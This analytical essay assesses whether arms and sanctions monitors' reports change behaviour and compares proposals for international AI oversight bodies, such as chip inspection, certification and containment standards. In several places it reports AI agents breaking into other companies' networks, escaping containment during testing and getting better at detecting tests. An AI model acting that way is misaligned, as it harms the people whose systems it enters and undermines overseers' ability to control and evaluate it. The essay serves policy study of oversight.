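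The MSMT's members also wanted to reach employers. They published the labour findings partly because of "the need to deter the employment of such labourers", according to a passage quoted in BCL's *Sanctions* (2026), a law firm's fortnightly newsletter. Newsletters like this carry a monitor's findings to companies that would never read a report of about 70 pages, but some detail gets lost. The MSMT estimated that monthly wages in Russia may be up to five times those in China, depending on the industry. BCL dropped both qualifications and compared monthly wages in China with an average wage of $7,500, which is the team's yearly figure. BCL's clients still received the warning, but that doesn't show that any employer changed its hiring.

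### Did the MSMT prompt the EU's October sanctions?

On 12 October 2026, 26 days after the labour report, the EU announced sanctions on North Koreans and Russian entities for allegedly contributing to North Korea's weapons programmes. The sanctions were part of the EU's largest package so far, which covered 1,569 people and entities, mainly in Russia's military industry, according to *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs* (Reddy, 2026).

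The designations followed the report but may not have resulted from it. The EU probably needed much longer than 26 days to prepare such a large package. The package mainly targeted Russia's war effort, which the EU had reason to act against whatever the MSMT published. The MSMT's May 2025 report, on arms transfers between North Korea and Russia, was also more relevant to that target than its report on labour.

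The report and the designations also likely have a common cause. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands belong to both the EU and the MSMT, and their officials could have given the same intelligence to both. In that case, the designations would have happened even without a public report.

Coincidences of this kind are common. Suppose governments announce new measures against North Korea 20 times a year (an invented number), on dates unrelated to monitors' reports. The chance that a given announcement misses the 30 days after a report is 335/365, or about 92%. The chance that all 20 miss it is (335/365)^20, or roughly 18%. So about four reports in five would be followed by an announcement within a month, and would seem to have caused it, even if nobody in government had read them.

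Better evidence would look different for each kind of effect.

| Effect | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | New names appear on a list after the report | The official reasons cite the report, or repeat details that first appeared in it |
| Action by national authorities | A seizure or expulsion follows | The case file shows that a finding in the report opened the investigation |
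| Change by companies or banks | A named company loses its bank account | Named companies lose accounts more often than similar companies that the report left out |
| Use in public argument | Politicians express the same worry | Politicians quote the finding and change their position |

Comparing companies that a report names with companies it leaves out is the most informative comparison, because a war or a new law would affect both groups. It is also hard, since monitors tend to name the worst offenders. The cuts governments made to the DPRK Panel's reports might help. If a word limit removed some cases for reasons unrelated to their seriousness, researchers could compare the companies in those cases with the companies that stayed in the reports.

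### What the first Global Dialogue did with the July report

The UN AI Panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no sanctions list and no power over companies. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led its session on safe and trustworthy AI, wrote in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) that the Panel is meant to build the evidence and the Dialogue to turn it into direction for policymakers, ideally with a clear roadmap.

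The timetable made that difficult. The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), so delegations had five days to read it. The organisers had been consulting since January and had received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Participants had therefore stated their priorities well before they could see the Panel's findings.

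Governments' priorities also didn't match the report's main warning, which was about safeguards. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Panel's November brief was closer to what governments had asked for. This suggests that governments may have influenced the Panel's choice of subject more than the Panel influenced their priorities.

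According to the UN's account of the opening, the report gave governments a shared evidence base "to build policy from". That is a contribution to discussion, and resolution 79/325 calls for little more. It does not oblige governments to respond to the Panel's findings or say what they will do about them. According to UN News, the next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first.

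### From the September brief to the Security Council

The brief on the OpenAI agents received a faster reaction. Secretary-General António Guterres backed it on 21 September, the day it came out, and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel. He can't order member states to explore a new international institution, and accounts differ on whether he urged them to. dpa-AFX reported that he "noted" a call by 22 countries to explore one, while the Emirati state news agency WAM reported in *غوتيريش يرحب بإطلاق مبادرة دولية لضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* that he urged member states to do so himself.

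Two days later Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, briefed the Security Council alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The Council had first met formally on AI in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting Bengio briefed as the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. The Panel has no mandate to report to the Council. Bengio was there because France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had convened the meeting.

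The brief did not cause the meeting, which was already planned when the brief was released. Newspapers covering the release mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would address the Council later that week. But the brief gave Bengio a recent, documented case to present. He told ambassadors that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

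Bengio also made recommendations, which the Panel is not allowed to do in its publications. He called for licences for frontier AI and, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. The Panel's brief had presented incident reporting only as one of several options. The ban on recommendations applies to the Panel's reports, so a co-chair can still give his own opinion. But ambassadors who heard the proposals from the Panel's co-chair may not have distinguished his views from its findings.

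Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also asked for international incident reporting. The governments that would have to create such a system were divided:

- France wanted common rules within the UN and a global mechanism for governing AI.
- Britain wanted rigorous testing, openness from companies and stronger defences, as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows.
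- China called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).
- Russia wanted each country to decide its own controls, with any talks held between governments and by consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.
- The United States opposed global governance of AI and wanted governments to share best practices instead.

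In July, Guterres welcomed the Panel's first report by saying, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Guterres meant that governments needed the Panel's science in order to act together, while Kratsios meant that they should build expertise at home rather than pursue global rules. Better evidence would not settle their disagreement over whether governments should act together.

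The Council held the meeting as a briefing, a format for hearing speakers, and reports from the chamber mention no decision that cited the brief or the July report. The most concrete step that week was an agreement outside the Council. Three days after the Panel published its brief, the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. But the two governments had been discussing such a system before their leaders met, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*, and the break-ins had been public since July. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the brief led to the agreement, as it was for the EU's sanctions. The European Commission, the one authority that could demand answers from OpenAI, had sent its first formal requests to developers in August, before the brief existed.

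The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* attributes part of this to the Council's lack of a systematic way to draw on the UN's new scientific bodies. It recommends recurring briefings on AI rather than a dedicated Council body, which would need more agreement among the permanent members than now exists. It also argues that the debates themselves have an effect, because an idea that states keep repeating, such as "meaningful human control", may eventually become customary law. That could happen, but customary law also depends on what states do, and it usually takes far longer to form than a generation of AI models lasts.

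### How the brief changed as people quoted it

The September brief's easiest effect to document is public argument. In *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the progressive American news site Common Dreams linked the brief to growing demands for regulation and quoted its technical findings at length.

Other coverage made the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sound more prescriptive than it was. The Panel wrote in its press release that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security". Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* turned this into a statement that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue". The newspaper also wrote that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of the technology. The Panel contributed to this impression by quoting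 a member, Qinghua Lu, in its press release as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

The same article quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, refusing to free AI companies from liability for the harm they cause. Bessent was responding to a company's warning about extinction, not to the Panel. Amodei had started that argument several days before the brief appeared.

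### Does a warning need someone who must respond?

One explanation for these results is that a warning changes little unless a particular recipient has a duty to respond. Some of the inspectors' experience supports this. Iraq, which was bound to comply, began destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles soon after UNMOVIC told it the missiles were banned. In 2025 the IAEA's Board, which had asked for the report on Iran, ruled on it within two weeks. The DPRK Panel also reported to a particular committee, but that committee was free not to act, and few designations followed.

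Laos is the strongest counterexample. It answered the MSMT although it had no duty to do so, and the team has no UN mandate and includes none of Laos's neighbours. The team also credited three other governments with taking steps of their own. These results are modest and come from governments with little at stake, but they show that naming a government can be enough to get a reply.

Banks and insurers are a broader counterexample, though the evidence is thinner. According to Penton-Voak, the DPRK Panel's former coordinator, they used the names in the Panel's reports while the committee was ignoring the Panel's recommendations. Nobody had appointed them to respond, but they had their own reason to, because a bank that handles money for a sanctioned business risks a heavy penalty.

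The claim is therefore too strong. A warning can work without a designated recipient if some of its readers would face consequences for ignoring it. Few readers of the UN AI Panel's brief would face any. A company that lets AI agents run on a poorly secured network breaks no international rule, and no bank will close its account because the Panel described the danger.

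## Which AI monitoring bodies have been proposed, and would they avoid the known failures?

A company loses nothing by ignoring a warning from the UN AI Panel. The most ambitious proposals for a new AI body would change that by making chip supplies or market access depend on outside inspection. Other proposed bodies would only set common safety standards or collect accident reports. The proposals describe what a new body should do in much more detail than who would appoint its staff, approve its reports or have the power to close it.

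### An agency that inspects data centres

In 2023 Guterres, the Pope and several companies and academics suggested an AI agency like the IAEA, but gave little detail. Belfield (2024) worked out a fuller design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agency would write safety standards for frontier AI, check that developers followed them, and help countries share in the research and its benefits. The IAEA has a similar double purpose under its statute, which is to spread peaceful nuclear energy and guard against misuse. Help with research would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

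Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, expects such an agency to grow in five steps:

1. National AI institutes test each new generation of models.
2. The institutes share data and run tests together.
3. Governments use AI summits to agree on standards and danger thresholds.
4. The agency starts to check compliance, at first simply by seeing whether companies have published what they promised and whether it matches the findings of regulators and outside testers.
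5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

The inspectors would check whether anyone had tampered with the chips' monitoring features, but would not read the company's models or data. Belfield limits the inspections this way because companies fear exposing their trade secrets. American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for the same reason.

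Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a developer had tampered with 5% of its chips (an invented figure). The chance that 60 randomly chosen chips were all untouched would be 0.95^60, or about 5%, so inspectors would have about a 95% chance of catching the cheating. If the developer had tampered with only 0.5%, the same 60 checks would catch it about a quarter of the time. But in a data centre with 200,000 chips, 0.5% is only 1,000 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

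A second agreement would enforce the agency's findings. The countries that make the most advanced AI chips would sell them in bulk only to countries the agency had found compliant, much as the NPT restricts nuclear exports. Belfield thinks chips would be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use nuclear goods on the main control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while one to three companies control many steps in chip production. New chips also make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a country couldn't simply stockpile chips and leave.

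Reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of chips. The agency could check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a chip were 8,000 km further away than its owner claimed, its reply would arrive about 80 milliseconds late over the round trip.

Two years later, governments have taken some of these steps. National institutes have tested frontier models and agreed on joint guidance. But in September 2026 the United States asked companies to withhold models from Britain, which also belongs to the institutes' network. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments said they hoped to have proposals for danger thresholds ready for the next summit, in France. In July 2026 the UN AI Panel found that developers were still setting their own thresholds. The institutes have made progress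 on methods, but governments have not accepted the limits that a monitor would check.

### Certifying countries or capping training

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a different body in 2023. Their international AI organisation would certify countries that regulate their AI developers properly, and leave oversight of the developers to national regulators. Belfield considers this the closest detailed proposal to the agency and says the two differ in degree. Trager and co-authors modelled the organisation on the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' controls on money laundering. States could enforce certification by refusing imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

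Certification would need fewer inspectors, and no international employee would have to see a company's secrets. But the organisation would know only what national regulators knew and were willing to share. It would also have to pass or fail a whole country, so it could criticise American oversight effectively only by refusing the United States a certificate. A sanctions panel, by contrast, could name one Chinese shipping company without condemning China's entire system of regulation.

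The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, drafted a treaty in 2025 that would go much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation anyone could use to train a model, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and verify compliance with both rules by tracking chips and how their owners use them.

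MIRI's proposed treaty would cap the computation used in training, which would give inspectors a number to measure against, as the limit on missile range did for UNMOVIC in Iraq. The cap would need regular revision, because better training methods get more capability from the same computation. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

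### What the scientists asked for in October

About 400 scientists made a narrower proposal on 13 October 2026. The news site Arab 48 reported that the published list had 406 signatures, including those of Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, told BetaKit that models "breaking containment during testing" had prompted the letter (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

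Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach and do from where it runs. The scientists wanted developers to begin by keeping models with hacking skills off outside networks, and to work on more reliable ways of isolating them. An international body would set containment standards, including for models that need an outside connection to be useful. Developers would have to report every containment failure to the body, and the public would eventually see the reports.

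This approach avoids some hard measurement questions. Testers can disagree about whether a model has a dangerous skill, but it is usually clear afterwards whether an agent got into someone else's computer. If the barrier holds, isolation also works without anyone having to predict how the model will behave. In a passage quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the signatories called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" rather than blaming everything on the models.

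Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed, compared the body's work to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He added that countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations.

The scientists left the design to consultation with governments and experts in AI and security. Somebody would have to decide which failures are serious enough to report, how long they may stay confidential, and whether the body may search a developer's records. Searches matter because a developer that has not looked for incidents can honestly report none, as Anthropic's overlooked January break-in showed. Reporting becomes compulsory only when a government passes a law, and the letter gives the proposed body no power over any company.

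Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had raised a broader idea with other G7 ministers in September. His "technology stability board" would deal with the testing, evaluation and release of models as well as incident reports, according to BetaKit. The idea is still under discussion.

### What governments asked for in September and November

The September declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is less than a page long. It lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Press reports gave the number of countries as 22. Other leaders can still sign the declaration.

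The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most tentative request was that UN members "explore" creating a new institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that they specified no thresholds and did not set up an agency or a testing regime.

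The two leaders who launched the declaration also differed on where to place the institution. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA but hoped that the G7 and G20 would take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, preferred an IAEA-like body within the UN. Stubb told Politico, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, that they should keep the options open so that nobody rejected the idea merely because the UN was involved.

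That flexibility may win support, but the choice of parent body would largely determine who could stop the institution. Five countries would have a veto over it if it were under the Security Council, but no country would if it were under the General Assembly. Placing it under the G7 would leave out China.

Two days after the declaration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the Security Council with a more gradual approach. According to Xinhua, he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models.

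The UN and Barbados hosted the summit in Bridgetown, the country's capital, on 23 November, with more than 250 participants. They issued a Call to Action that asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity. They did not intend the summit to produce a treaty. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the Call to Action as a political appeal without firm promises of money, and reports no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

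Accounts of what Guterres asked for at the summit differ. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged states to develop a framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as asking them to "begin discussions" on one, which they could easily do without producing the framework Xinhua describes.

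In his opening speech, reported in WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres spoke of comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents. He did not want identical rules everywhere. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework should help each country build its own ways of evaluating and managing risks. Rich countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures Gill gave in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

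There is some reason to doubt that a one-year deadline would be met. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI to be operational and strongly enforced by the end of 2026 (Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*). Governments had agreed on none by early December 2026. Guterres will also leave office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

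### The proposals compared

The table compares the bodies that Belfield, the scientists and the political leaders proposed. Much of it is empty because the proposers left the answers to later negotiations.

| Question | Belfield's agency | Scientists' body | September declaration | Bridgetown framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the staff? | Not specified | Left to consultation | Not specified | Left to negotiation |
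| How does the mandate continue? | Not specified, though the IAEA needs no renewal | Left to consultation | Not specified | Left to negotiation |
| What may it enter or see? | Company documents and remote signals from chips; later, data centres | Incident reports from developers | Enough to "enable verification", with no list of rights | Independent tests of advanced models, with no access right yet |
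| Who controls publication? | Not specified | The public sees reports eventually; no date given | Not specified | Left to negotiation |
| List or assessment? | Findings on whether countries and companies meet standards | Mainly a descriptive listing | An assessment, if it must say when a model crosses a threshold | Comparable assessments and lessons from incidents |
| Who must respond? | Countries that export chips | Developers must report; no one must act on the reports | States would meet when a model crosses a threshold | Nobody yet |

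Trager's proposed organisation would see mainly what national regulators showed it, and importing countries would respond to its findings. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the states that had accepted the cap would have to respond when anyone exceeded it.

The September declaration implies the most demanding task. Before an institution can convene states because a model has crossed a threshold, someone must set the threshold, choose the test and declare the result, and the declaration doesn't say who. If the developer decides, it can delay the meeting by delaying the test. If the member states decide by consensus, the developer's own government can delay the meeting too.

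### How they would cope with the older failures

A permanent agency like the IAEA would have no renewal vote for a hostile government to block. It would still need its members to admit inspectors, and Iran's refusal after the attacks of 2025 shows how quickly an inspectorate can lose the ability to reach even its routine conclusions. Belfield's agency would be especially vulnerable to members withdrawing in its early years because it would grow out of voluntary cooperation. A register run by a university or a nonprofit would be safe from a veto but could close for lack of money.

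Governments would probably fight harder over a report's wording if its findings had larger consequences. Few governments lost anything when the 1267 Monitoring Team described a threat, whereas a country could lose its supply of chips if Belfield's proposed agency found it non-compliant. Entries in an incident register are shorter and more factual, but the DPRK Panel's experience suggests that governments would argue about which incidents to include. A fixed date for automatic publication would make it harder for governments to delay publication through such disputes, though nobody has yet proposed one.

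Belfield's agency would best avoid depending on governments' intelligence, because it would gather its own evidence from chip signals and visits to data centres. For its first few years, though, it would work from company publications and the results of national institutes. Trager's organisation would rely on governments permanently. The scientists' register would rely mostly on developers, although it could also take reports from victims such as Hugging Face and compare the two accounts.

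Most of the proposals would repeat the failure to include major powers. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council signed the September declaration, nor did Japan or India. Belfield would like China to join the agency, so that nobody could gain by ignoring the agency's standards, but expects it to consist of American allies. This is because of rivalry between the United States and China, China's objections to American controls on chip exports, and fear of Chinese spying.

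Such an agency would resemble the MSMT in its membership, but its members would let it inspect their own companies, whereas the MSMT's members report on outsiders. The agency's members would therefore have a motive to question weak findings, which the MSMT's members lack. But the agency would learn little about developers in China, the second-largest AI power. Only MIRI's treaty makes both leading powers central from the start, which also makes it the hardest to establish.

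### Is existing law enough?

Some critics think a new body is unnecessary. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said a few days before the scientists' letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Reuters. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures rather than evidence of a threat to human existence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Hugging Face break-in on the company's management, not the agents, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*.

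Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology. He says a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. The EU and the United States could already enforce European law and the laws against hacking, and hold developers liable. He thinks the recklessness would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

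The proposers' main reply is that the risks cross borders. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this reason for signing the September declaration (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at Bridgetown that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. A small country can pass a law requiring this, but may struggle to enforce it against a company abroad, or even to establish what the agent did.

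Spielkamp is right about speed. The European Commission had answers from OpenAI and Anthropic by 24 November, the day after Guterres asked for a framework that does not yet exist. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for inspections. But enforcement deals with one company and one offence at a time, and the Commission must keep much of what it learns confidential. A shared register could show that the same weakness had caused failures at several companies in different countries.

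LeCun's view gives more reason to doubt predictions of extinction than to reject containment standards, which are a remedy for bad engineering. The conflict between punishment and reporting is harder to resolve, because an executive who might go to prison over an incident has a strong motive to keep it out of a register. Aviation investigators reduce this problem by keeping the search for causes separate from decisions about blame, and an AI register would need a similar rule about whether prosecutors could use its reports.

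### Can anyone check what AI developers do?

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, doubts that an IAEA for AI is possible. He told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October that calls for a comprehensive ban were politically understandable but that verifying one was technically almost impossible. Governments and companies may keep their most advanced work secret. AI also has a vast number of users, serves civilian and military purposes, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems. Kozyulin thought the Pentagon understood these difficulties too.

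Belfield had answered a similar objection by distinguishing the finished model, a file that people can copy, from its training, which takes chips, buildings and electricity. If the trends of 2024 continue, a frontier training run in 2030 would be difficult to hide, because it could use 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4, and 5 gigawatts of power, enough for a city of a million people.

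Kozyulin's argument is strongest for models that already exist, which a chip inspector could hardly stop anyone from copying. It also applies to a ban on all uses, which neither Belfield nor the September signatories want. Belfield's argument is strongest for training, though Belfield accepts that it would weaken if better algorithms made training much cheaper or if developers could spread it over many sites. Controlling training would not have caught everything, either. OpenAI's agents did not need a secret data centre to break into Hugging Face, so an inspector who counted chips would have seen nothing wrong. The scientists' containment standards address that danger more directly.

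Other critics of the IAEA comparison say that governments do not agree on the danger of AI today as they did on the nuclear danger in 1957. Belfield replied in 2024 that independent tests would supply the missing evidence. This argument is weaker now because models have become better at detecting tests. The break-ins of 2026, which the September signatories cited, did more to unite those governments than any published test score.

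### The American refusal

The United States objects to international control in principle, as Trump told the General Assembly in September. According to Transformer, the government's 2025 AI Action Plan supported cooperation among "likeminded nations" but said that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations", pushed cultural agendas at odds with American values, or come under the influence of Chinese companies.

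Stubb replies that guardrails would serve the interests of both the United States and China, and that the institution need not belong to the UN. This answers the objection to the UN but not the one about authority, because even a body outside the UN would limit what the US government alone decides if it could verify what American companies do.

Under Belfield's proposal, countries would accept inspection so that they could keep buying chips. This incentive would work on almost every country except the United States, which designs the leading chips and leads the export controls. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control other essential steps in chip production, and Belfield expects them to join mainly because they share the concern about frontier AI's risks. But they are American allies and are unlikely to use chips to force the United States into an agency. Without American support,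 the agency would therefore lose its main means of enforcement, as well as the main country it is meant to monitor.

Other countries could apply pressure on their own by setting conditions for access to their markets. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. Mottley wanted buyers to insist on a way to switch off the AI they bought. The EU could probably get companies to accept such conditions, because they want its customers. Barbados is a much smaller market, and a company could stop selling there instead.

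The companies have been more willing than the US government to support international monitoring. In June 2026, as Gizmodo reported, OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog. But a company cannot promise foreign inspectors access that the US government forbids. In October the Trump administration lifted its block on early access for Britain's AISI, but it can reimpose the block at any time.
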